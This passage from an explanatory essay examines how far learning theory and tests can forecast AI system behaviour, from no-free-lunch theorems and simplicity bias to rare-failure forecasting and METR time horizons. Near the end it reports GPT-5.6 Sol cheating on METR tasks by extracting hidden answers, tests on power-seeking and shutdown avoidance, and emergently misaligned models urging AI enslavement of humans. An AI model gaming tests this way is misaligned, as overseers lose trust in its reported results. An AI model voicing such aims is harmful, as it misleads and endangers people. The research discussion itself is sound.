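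The *Littlestone dimension* of a class of functions is the number of mistakes an opponent can force even the best learner to make when the true function is in the class. Suppose oatmeal is tasty if it is hotter than some threshold, and bowls come at only seven temperatures, so there are eight possible rules. The opponent presents a bowl at the middle temperature and calls the learner's prediction wrong, whatever it is, which leaves four rules. The opponent then does this twice more, each time using the middle of the temperatures still in doubt, which leaves two rules and then one. The learner has made three mistakes, so the Littlestone dimension is 3, while the VC dimension of the same class is only 1.

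Spelda and Stritecky treat a model's response as a series of predictions about whether each word or word fragment belongs in the safest response. They assume that the model can give that response, because its developers trained it to. The smallest upper bound that can be guaranteed on its number of mistakes is then the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses.

Other researchers had already shown that this number is hard even to approximate. Under a widely used but unproved assumption about the difficulty of certain logic puzzles, no algorithm can approximate it to within a constant factor in *polynomial time*, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that alignment can be unpredictable for anyone without full access to the safe responses.

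They think this is partly good news, since attackers face the same difficulty when trying to make a model give a particular unsafe response. They also suggest that it strengthens Schurz's case for meta-induction, because if people can't work out in advance how many mistakes a system will make, they have more reason to learn from its mistakes as efficiently as possible.

The hardness result shows that no fast algorithm works for every class of functions, but particular classes can be easy, as the temperature rules are. A rough upper limit on the number of mistakes is always easy to find. If a learner always goes with the majority of the functions that still fit, each mistake rules out at least half of them, so a class of a million functions allows at most 19 mistakes.

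Spelda and Stritecky also infer that we can't predict whether a response will be safe until the model has produced it and somebody has inspected it, but this doesn't follow. The Littlestone dimension describes how well the best possible learner does against the worst possible opponent, while an evaluator usually wants to know how often an actual model will fail with actual users. If 10,000 requests drawn at random from real use produce 20 unsafe responses, the evaluator can forecast about two per 1,000 for further requests from the same source without knowing the Littlestone dimension.

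## What real training adds to the formal setting

The no-free-lunch theorems cover every possible learner and every possible target. In practice, developers train a few kinds of network on data from a fairly orderly world, and an evaluator usually knows something about the networks and the data. Some of this knowledge conflicts with what the theorems assume about how the system itself learns, while some conflicts only with the assumption that the evaluator has no idea what kind of system to expect.

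### Five differences from practice

The averaged theorems give equal weight to every way of labelling the inputs. This weighting is wrong for real labels, which mostly come from processes with some regularity. The worst-case theorems use no weighting and still hold, but the targets on which a given learner fails may never occur in practice.

A network's *architecture* is its formula before training has set the adjustable numbers. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, which builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it is. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) lists other examples, such as stacking many layers, which suits complicated functions composed of simpler ones. The theorems hold for every learner, whatever its architecture. But a uniform prior over trained systems ignores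 how they were built, and an evaluator who knows the architecture has reason to expect some functions more than others.

Gradient descent gives the evaluator another such reason. The counting arguments treat all the functions that fit the training data alike, but gradient descent starts from particular random weights and moves in small steps, so it can reach some of those functions far more often than others. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) also includes the initial weights, the loss function and early stopping among the factors that shape a network's inductive bias.

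Developers first *pre-train* a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of human text. Wolpert's theorem assumes that the labels in the data depend on the target only through its values at the inputs in the data. Text breaks this condition, because a cookbook may state that reeking oatmeal is disgusting even if no labelled example contains a reeking bowl. Giving equal weight to every combination of texts and targets restores the theorem, but it also implies that cookbooks carry no information about food.

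After pre-training, the network may learn to imitate example answers, then to produce answers that human raters prefer, and then to complete tasks by trial and error. The theorems assume a single target and a single loss function, so they don't apply to the whole process until someone specifies which target matters. In trial-and-error training, as *You Are What You Eat* points out, the system's own actions also help determine its data. Multiple stages can make a system harder to evaluate, because a late stage may change its behaviour only superficially. The paper suggests that safety training may have this flaw, because other researchers have found that further training easily undoes it.

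### Real labels are compressible

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2024), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues measured how far real data are from the uniform case. An ordinary compression program shrank a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. It shrank the same data, shuffled at random, only to 837 megabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the text.

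The theorems average over labels rather than inputs, but a model that predicts labels better than chance can also compress the labels. Suppose 50,000 images belong to ten equally common classes. A plain list of the labels takes about 166,000 bits. If a trained network gives every correct label a probability of 1/2, someone who has the images and the network can recover the labels from a code of 50,000 bits, one per label. If the network compresses to less than 116,000 bits, the network and code together are shorter than the list. Goldblum and colleagues made large savings of this kind on most of the tabular datasets they tried and on standard image datasets. Random labels almost never allow such savings, because so few random sequences are compressible.

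A large set of random labels can almost never be compressed, and a no-free-lunch theorem follows from this. A small classifier that predicted the labels well would compress them. So with high probability, no classifier of limited size does appreciably better than guessing, even on the labels it learned from.

The savings from compression are good evidence that the uniform prior is a bad description of the data people have collected. They can't show that the regularities will continue, because the existing data would compress just as well if all later data were random. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can mathematically prove such facts about real datasets. They also write that the theorems should play no part in discussions of which inductive biases to build into models. That seems too dismissive, since their own explanation of why networks learn well assumes that real data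 are simple, and the theorems imply that any such explanation must assume something about the world.

### Networks that favour simple functions

Compressible data help only a learner whose inductive bias suits them. To test whether a bias meant for pictures works on other data, Goldblum and colleagues took tables on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature. They trained a small convolutional network on these images. Neighbouring pixels had no special connection, so the network's built-in assumption about position was no help, but the network still predicted well. A guarantee based only on its training errors and compressed size came close to its actual test error. This suggests that a general preference for simple functions accounted for most of the network's success.

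They also tested versions of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, on number sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which the formula (2 + *i*) × *i* produces when *i* is 0, 1, 2 and 3. The probability the models gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer, and the bias toward simple sequences was stronger in the largest version than in a much smaller one.

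GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text. The researchers therefore generated sequences of 0s and 1s with an older model, GPT-2, before and after pre-training. The table gives the average complexity of 100-digit sequences. A sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniform random choice | 98.36 |
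| Untrained GPT-2 (three sizes) | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest of the three | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, middle size | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest of the three | 46.34 |

The difference between the untrained networks and random choice is only about a third of a digit, though with 100,000 sequences from each source it is too consistent to be luck. Pre-training lowered the average by 37 to 52 digits. An average understates a preference for a few very simple sequences, and when the untrained networks produced sequences of only ten digits, the probability of a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity. Even so, most of the finished models' preference for simple sequences seems to have come from their pre-training data.

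### Weakening the preference on purpose

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Chris Mingard and colleagues asked whether a preference for simplicity is what makes networks generalise. Earlier researchers had found the preference but had no good way to change it, so they could not rule out some other property of the networks as the cause.

Their main experiment resembles the oatmeal example but has seven yes-or-no features instead of three, which gives 128 kinds of input. A ten-layer network learned the labels of 64 of them perfectly. That leaves 2<sup>64</sup> (about 18 billion billion) functions that fit, and a learner that chose one at random would on average be right on half of the other 64 inputs. To measure the network's bias before training, the researchers set its weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. In one type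 of network, they could weaken the bias toward simple functions by drawing the weights from a wider range.

The networks with the weaker preference made considerably more mistakes on unseen inputs when the targets were simple. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets. The theorems imply that, averaged over all targets, neither kind beats a random choice among the functions that fit.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough, because the number of functions doubles with every extra bit of complexity. If each function's probability halves with every extra bit, the two effects cancel, and simple and complex functions have about the same total probability before training. If each function's probability falls by a factor of only 2<sup>0.8</sup> per bit, the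 functions with a complexity of 120 bits are together about a million times as probable as those with 20 bits, and the learner will usually find a complex function that fits the data.

The researchers saw a similar pattern with handwritten digits and small photographs, where networks with a weaker preference for simplicity also made more errors. Those networks were too big for the full calculation, so this evidence is less direct. Mingard and colleagues say they explain only why large networks generalise at all. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that the training procedure introduces.

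### Large networks and soft preferences

Today's networks are large enough to fit almost any training data, even with random labels. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that this flexibility doesn't harm generalization if the learner has a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for some functions over others that doesn't exclude any.

Wilson's running example is fitting a curve to data points. A formula with powers of *x* up to the fifteenth can fit almost anything, including noise. But if training penalises the higher powers more than the lower ones, the formula uses them only when they are needed to fit the data. Wilson compared the penalised formula with a quadratic and an unpenalised fifteenth-power formula on three problems. The penalised formula did at least as well as both at every size of training set.

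Goldblum and colleagues combined two image classifiers, with a penalty for relying on the larger one. The smaller classifier was right on 93.8% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 69.8% of ImageNet, a much larger collection. The larger one scored 72.0% and 81.1%. The combination scored 93.9% and 81.1%, about the same as the better classifier on each set. On a third set, CIFAR-100, it scored 72.0%, below the smaller classifier's 75.2%.

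A network with many weights is not necessarily complex. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one that could fit the data. Wilson adds that, after training, larger networks often compress to smaller files than small networks do.

This matters for the PAC-Bayes bounds described earlier, because we can give each function a weight that depends on its compressed size. With 50,000 examples, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits then has a penalty of about 0.08. One that compresses to 100,000 bits has a penalty of 0.83, which makes the bound useless. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that guarantees, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. So a guarantee can be possible even when a network can compute so many functions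 that the bound for empirical risk minimisation is useless. But the CIFAR-10 guarantee covers only further photographs from the same source.

Researchers disagree about how much of the preference comes from gradient descent. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) treats the optimisation method's bias as central, since networks can represent almost any function. Wilson and Goldblum and colleagues think the architecture matters more. They cite an experiment in which other researchers drew weights at random until a network fitted the training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. If they are right, an evaluator could learn a good deal about a network's bias by sampling random weights, without following its training.

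### One recipe, many systems

A preference for simple functions still leaves more than one possible outcome of training. Mingard and colleagues trained a small network 1,000 times on the same task, starting from different random weights, and the resulting networks computed many different functions.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had shown something similar with BERT, an early language model. They *fine-tuned* it 100 times, each time training the pre-trained model further to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary examples. Their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first.

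*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the versions differed only in the random initial weights of the final layer and in how training grouped the examples into batches. The worst ones used a strategy close to comparing the words in the two sentences while ignoring their order. The paper also describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues found that the successful and unsuccessful versions occupy separate regions of the space of possible weights, with worse settings in between, so training had reached two different kinds of solution.

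Some variation between runs is noise from a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examines 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT on another task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so little of its variation came from the finite test set.

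D'Amour and colleagues called the general problem *underspecification*. *You Are What You Eat* explains that the training data don't determine a unique solution, and that solutions that do equally well on those data may work in quite different ways and behave differently on other inputs. The BERT experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because BERT is tiny by current standards and we can't infer from the figures how much today's models vary.

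They do show why an evaluator should distinguish a training recipe from a finished system. Someone who knew the recipe and the results of the 100 runs could forecast that another run would score about 84% on ordinary examples, but could only forecast a score between 0% and 66% on the swapped sentences. A short test on such sentences after the run would have narrowed this range considerably. But that test would be little help in predicting the next run, so a developer who retrains a system needs to repeat it.

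### What an evaluator can infer from a simplicity bias

If both oatmeal rules fit the training data, an evaluator who knows that the system favours simple functions should expect it to have learned the shorter rule, "tasty if hot".

How confident the evaluator should be in this forecast depends on how much simpler the shorter rule is. If a function's probability halves with every extra bit of complexity, an error of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. Available measurements can be off by much more than ten bits. Goldblum and colleagues describe their upper limits on complexity as probably very loose.

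The comparison also depends on the language we use to describe the rules. These experiments measured simplicity by the length of the shortest formula for a sequence, the length of a repeating block, how well a list of 128 labels compresses, and, for pictures, how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. It isn't obvious how to apply any of these measures to a behaviour such as answering honestly.

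A short program isn't always easy for a network to learn, either. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the architecture of most language models, do only a limited amount of computation for each input, so they can't carry out many short algorithms that would generalise well and may learn shortcuts instead. Pre-training could also make some behaviours with long descriptions easier to learn, by giving a network human concepts that would otherwise take many bits to describe. That is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

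Even with the right measure, the behaviour developers want may not be the simplest one that fits. *You Are What You Eat* argues that human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a crude rule that complies on most training inputs could be much simpler. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, the function that the strongly biased network found most often was typically simpler than the target. But a system that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere needs some way to distinguish training from other situations, so it may take more bits to specify than one that behaves well everywhere. The bias towards simplicity can therefore favour the intended behaviour over some alternatives and favour other alternatives over it.

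*You Are What You Eat* also uses a result from *singular learning theory*, a branch of Bayesian statistics, to argue that a crude rule can win even when it fits the data slightly worse. Suppose the intended solution has a lower average loss by an amount *d*, and the crude one has a lower complexity, on a measure called the local learning coefficient, by an amount *c*. With *n* examples, and ignoring smaller terms, a Bayesian learner prefers the crude solution as long as

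*n* / ln *n* < *c* / *d*.

If *c* is 10 and *d* is 0.01, the crude solution stays ahead until there are about 9,100 examples. The theorem concerns Bayesian learning, and gradient descent may behave differently. The paper cites one experiment in which small transformers followed the predicted order, approaching a simpler solution first and a more complex one later. In that experiment, however, the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one memorised the training data.

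*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. If engineers have struggled with a problem for decades, a trivial solution that does well even on held-out test data probably relies on a superficial feature of those data. The paper proposes training a deliberately limited network on the same data. If even that network does well, the data probably contain a shortcut. An evaluator could use this check to decide which unfamiliar inputs to test.

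This advice is compatible with the case for Occam's razor because the two concern different errors. A simple function that fits many examples will probably have a low error on further examples from the same source, and the shortcut may well be such a function. The advice concerns the shortcut's error when the source changes.

### Predicting behaviour before training

Several theories make predictions about a network before it is trained. Scaling laws predict a model's average loss from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used. For some kernel methods, which are simplified relatives of neural networks, researchers can calculate the expected error from how well the target matches the kinds of functions the method learns most easily.

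Mingard and colleagues predicted how complex the functions learned by their small networks would be. They combined the probability of each function before training with its chance of fitting the training examples. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs, for instance, has about a 0.12% chance (0.9<sup>64</sup>) of fitting 64 random examples. The predictions captured the main trends in what the trained networks learned. But the researchers had to know the target in advance and compare it with many other functions, which they could not do even for networks that classify handwritten digits.

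None of these theories predicts how a large system will behave on inputs far from its training data. This gap is central to the argument of *You Are What You Eat*. Developers try to make systems safe mainly by changing the training data, which shapes the structures inside the network. Those structures determine how the network behaves beyond that data, but nobody understands the whole process from data to behaviour. The paper concludes that we currently have no basis for confidence in our ability to align advanced AI. It calls for a mathematical account of what interpretability methods find inside networks and a science of which patterns to put into the data.

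Developers might reply that they have built capable systems without such a theory. The paper answers that engineers also built the first steam engines by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics to run them safely at extreme pressures and temperatures. The analogy is a reasonable warning about unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't show that a comparable theory of neural networks is achievable.

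Without a theory, an evaluator can still make rough forecasts from what is known about the training data, as people did with the five-legged dogs. A useful theory would have to make such forecasts more detailed. For example, it might explain in advance why the models in the later test gave the usual count far more often for altered bugs than for altered buildings.

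## How far forecasts from tests reach

If a system fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For small *p* this is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate on inputs from the same source is at most about 3/*n*. For 299 tests, this limit is about 1%.

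Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons, who may think an operation is safe because none of their patients has had a particular complication. After 50 operations without one, the risk could still be 6%. They give the rule only for more than 30 cases because it is less accurate for smaller numbers. With ten cases, it gives 30%, whereas the exact limit is 26%.

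After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, so a million uses could produce 300 failures. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million tests without a failure.

The tests must also be independent. Suppose the 10,000 tests are 100 questions, each reworded 100 times, and the system treats every rewording of a question alike. The evaluator then learns no more than from 100 tests, so the limit is 3%.

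### When some of the inputs are new

When the distribution of inputs shifts between testing and use, a fixed system's failure rate can rise by at most the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between a set's probability in testing and its probability in use. The bound holds because the inputs on which the system fails are one such set.

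Suppose 1% of the inputs in use are of a kind nobody tested, and the other 99% resemble the test inputs. The distance is then 1%, and after 10,000 tests without a failure the limit rises from 0.03% to about 1.03%. The table gives the limit for other cases.

| Share of use that is of an untested kind | Limit after 10,000 tests | Limit after 1,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
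| 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.1003% |
| 1% | 1.03% | 1.0003% |
| 10% | 10.03% | 10.0003% |

If 1% of the inputs in use are of a kind the tests didn't cover, running a hundred times as many tests of the old kind hardly lowers the upper limit on the failure rate, because that limit allows for the system failing on every new input.

That possibility may be very unlikely. If *r* is the failure rate on the new inputs, the overall rate is at most about 0.03% + *r*/100. The test results don't determine *r*, but an evaluator who knows how similar systems perform on such inputs might have good reason to expect it to be low.

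If the evaluator runs 300 tests on the new kind of input and sees no failures, *r* is probably below 1%, and the overall limit falls to about 0.04%. (We can be at least 90% confident that both limits hold.) These 300 tests lower the limit far more than another 990,000 of the old kind would, but the evaluator can run them only if they know what the new kind is.

### A bound for new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) study a similar problem for learners in *A theory of learning from different domains*. In one of their examples, a company trains a spam filter on its current users' email and wants to adapt it for a new user, who receives different email. Their first theorem shows that the filter's error rate for the new user is at most the sum of its error rate for the current users, a distance between the two distributions of email, and the average difference between the correct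 labels for the current users and the new user.

The distance in their theorem is twice the total variation distance, but Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version that uses the total variation distance. The theorem includes a term for labels because the same message may be spam to one person and a wanted newsletter to another. An evaluator needs this term to predict how many mistakes the filter will make, but can ignore it when predicting only which messages the filter will block, because the filter's outputs don't depend on whose labels are right.

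The theorem is hard to use, as Ben-David and colleagues explain, because nobody can accurately estimate the total variation distance between arbitrary distributions from a finite sample. The distance also counts differences that may be irrelevant to the system's errors. Their second theorem therefore considers only differences that matter to some class *H* of possible functions, which includes the trained system. Apart from a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, it states that

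error in use ≤ error in testing + *d*/2 + λ.

For each pair of functions in *H*, we compare how often the two disagree in testing with how often they disagree in use, and *d*/2 is the largest difference. The last term, λ (unrelated to Carnap's λ), is the lowest sum of error in testing and error in use that any single function in *H* achieves.

To prove the bound, let *g* be the function that achieves this lowest total. Whenever the system is wrong in use, either *g* is wrong too or the system disagrees with *g*. So the system's error in use is at most *g*'s error in use plus the rate at which the two disagree there. This disagreement rate is at most *d*/2 higher than their disagreement rate in testing. In testing, they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their testing errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

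We can check the bound with the two rules for oatmeal. Suppose *H* contains only "tasty if hot" and "tasty if hot and not reeking", and the trained system has learned the first. Testing included no hot, reeking bowls, but the kitchen has since changed supplier and they now make up half of all bowls. The two rules never disagreed in testing and now disagree half the time, so *d*/2 is 50%. If the second rule is correct, it makes no errors anywhere, so λ is zero. The bound is then 50%, which equals the system's error rate in use.

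An evaluator can estimate *d* without tasting anything, because *d* depends only on how many bowls are hot and reeking. More generally, Ben-David and colleagues show that we can estimate such a distance by training a classifier to tell the two sources of inputs apart. If the best classifier of a suitable type misclassifies 10% of the inputs from each source, half the distance is 80%. If it does no better than guessing, the distance is zero.

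But λ includes an error rate in the new conditions, and we can't estimate that without correct labels from those conditions. Suppose hot, reeking bowls are tasty when bright and disgusting when dull, and half of them are bright. Each rule is then wrong about a quarter of all the new bowls, so λ is 25% and the bound rises to 75%. The test results and the temperature, brightness and smell of every bowl are the same as before, so the evaluator can discover the difference only by tasting some hot, reeking bowls.

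Ben-David and colleagues say openly that they expect λ to be small in the cases that interest them. If no function does well in both settings, they say, nobody can hope to find a good one by training in only the first. A small λ is often a sensible assumption for spam, but results from the old conditions don't show whether it holds in the new ones.

The bound also helps little with a large neural network. The class of functions such a network can compute is so rich that, for almost any set of inputs, some pair of functions in the class will disagree on that set. So *d*/2 will be close to the total variation distance, and the second theorem will be hardly better than the first.

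### Forecasting rare failures

Even if the inputs in use resemble the test inputs, there may be far more of them. After 900 tests without a failure, the rule of three gives a range of zero to about 300 failures in the next 90,000 uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to improve on this estimate by measuring how close each test came to a failure.

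A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the probability that it produces the behaviour in question. A test that samples one answer per query will almost always miss a behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000, but researchers can often calculate that probability directly from the model.

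Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest probability is usually higher in a larger set of queries. Jones and colleagues found that if *Q* is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, ln(−ln *Q*) often falls roughly in a straight line as ln *n* rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extended it to larger *n*.

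Suppose only one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10<sup>−6</sup>, and only one in 1,000 has a probability above 10<sup>−4</sup>. Going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 divides the size of the exponent by 1.5, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold step does the same, one query in 10,000 will exceed 10<sup>−2.67</sup>, or about 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 will exceed 10<sup>−1.78</sup>, or about 1 in 60. So an evaluator who has never seen a harmful answer can forecast that a query with a substantial chance of producing one will eventually turn up.

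The main experiments concerned dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological subjects. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each subject, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the results of up to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the test-set scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error of each method in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

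| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Probability of at least one target output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The last row matters because rare outputs become likely over enough queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The researchers simulated up to 500,000 queries for this row.

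The line did better than the bell curve in every row, but its errors are still large. An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900. Some of the remaining forecasts must be very far off. Forecasts that are too low make a system look safer than it is, and the line produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

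Forecasts also depended on which queries were in the test set, since only ten of those queries determine the line. Averaging over many test sets halved the error in forecasting the share of queries above a threshold. In practice, an evaluator usually has only one test set, but using a larger one also helps.

Jones and colleagues ran a similar test on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, instead of the query. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer had an average error of only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, rising to 0.14 in the harder cases where no system prompt in the test set made the bad answer more likely than not. They warn that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect what it does in more open-ended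 situations.

The test results alone did not favour the line over the bell curve. The line relies on extreme value theory, in which the largest of many random values usually follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, by analogy with scaling laws. This assumption is the evaluator's inductive bias, and they could check it against the later queries.

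The researchers could check their forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test set. Deployed models answer billions of queries, and the researchers expect the trend to continue that far but could not afford to test it. They also kept the source of the queries the same. In practice, attackers change their queries when they learn what works, and users find new uses for a model as it improves.

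### Predicting success on new tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a way to forecast success on tasks that a model has not attempted. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a human expert would take over each one. It then fits a curve to the results:

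probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>).

Here *t* is the time the human expert needs, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent has a 50% chance of success when *t* equals *h*, so METR calls *h* the agent's *50% time horizon*. This horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. For example, if *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, the agent has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task.

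METR (2026) tested how well curves of this kind predict results on unfamiliar tasks. It used about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. For each model and family, METR removed all the results for that family, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. The predictions were best when all the models shared the same *β*. So evidence about other models improved the forecasts for each one, much as knowing about a system's predecessors can help an evaluator.

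Even a good curve may be little help in predicting performance on a particular task. METR estimates GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it should succeed in about half its attempts at tasks of roughly that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast of 50% is about right for a random task of this length, but someone who knew what distinguished the tasks it always completed from those it always failed could forecast much better.

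Forecasts for other kinds of work are even less certain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons on science questions, mathematics contests and software tasks were all between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. But METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The tasks METR used have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier ones. An evaluator might therefore reasonably assume that horizons are also rising for a new kind of work, but not that they are similar in length to those already measured.

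### At the edge of the tasks

None of METR's tasks would take a person more than 30 hours. As models approach that limit, they fail few of the long tasks, and the estimated horizon depends more on the analyst's choices. METR examined this for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated.

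| Model and method | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, standard method | 12 hours |
| Opus 4.6, private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Opus 4.6, corrected for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Opus 4.6, private tasks only, with the same correction | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, attempts with cheating left out | 71 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | over 270 hours |

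Leaving out the public tasks made little difference for most models, but it lowered the result for Opus 4.6 because that model did very well on a handful of public optimisation tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the analyst suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

The correction for task lengths addresses errors in the estimates of how long people take. Some estimates are too high and some too low, and the longest tasks in the collection are likely to have been overestimated. The analyst added extra random errors to the lengths, watched how the horizon changed, and extended that trend backwards to guess the horizon without errors. This is itself an extrapolation, and METR warns against taking the corrected figures too seriously.

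The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimate. When the analyst replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, its estimated horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, gives an example of the opposite error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed everything between two and four hours.

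Several of the alternative curves predicted the held-out families about as well as the standard one, but their estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5. Like the two rules for oatmeal, the curves diverge mainly beyond the data. METR considers the choice of curve less important than the choice of tasks, which often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

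METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on how it counts attempts in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures may understate what the model could do without cheating, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Excluding them removes all the data for several of the long tasks and gives a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

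METR treats none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, because OpenAI had shared other benchmark results and progress had followed a steady trend for years. This forecast seems reasonable, and most of its support came from outside the test. METR now warns that its tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the main researchers behind the method also wrote that many people overstate how precise the figures are.

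### Emergent misalignment

All of these forecasts concern a system that stays the same. Developers often train a finished system further, and the old test results may not hold for the new one.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But when asked ordinary questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes claimed that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of these questions, it gave such answers, which the researchers call misaligned, 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. When they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1 instead, the rate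 was about 50%.

The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict the result, and Turner, Soligo and colleagues say a survey before publication showed that it was highly unexpected. The experts knew that the new data contained bad code, but that wasn't enough to tell them how the model would answer questions about philosophy or marriage. With the five-legged dogs, by contrast, knowledge of the training data supported a good forecast.

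With hindsight, "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general" both fit the 6,000 examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that models can learn the narrow behaviour, but the general one is more stable and efficient. This is consistent with the idea that networks tend to learn simple functions, but nobody had used that idea to predict the result.

Control experiments show that the insecure code alone did not cause the broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that the misalignment disappeared when the training data gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security. Models trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned either. The researchers suggest that the model learns from the intentions the training answers seem to reveal. If so, an evaluator who knew only the content of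 those answers would have lacked the most important fact.

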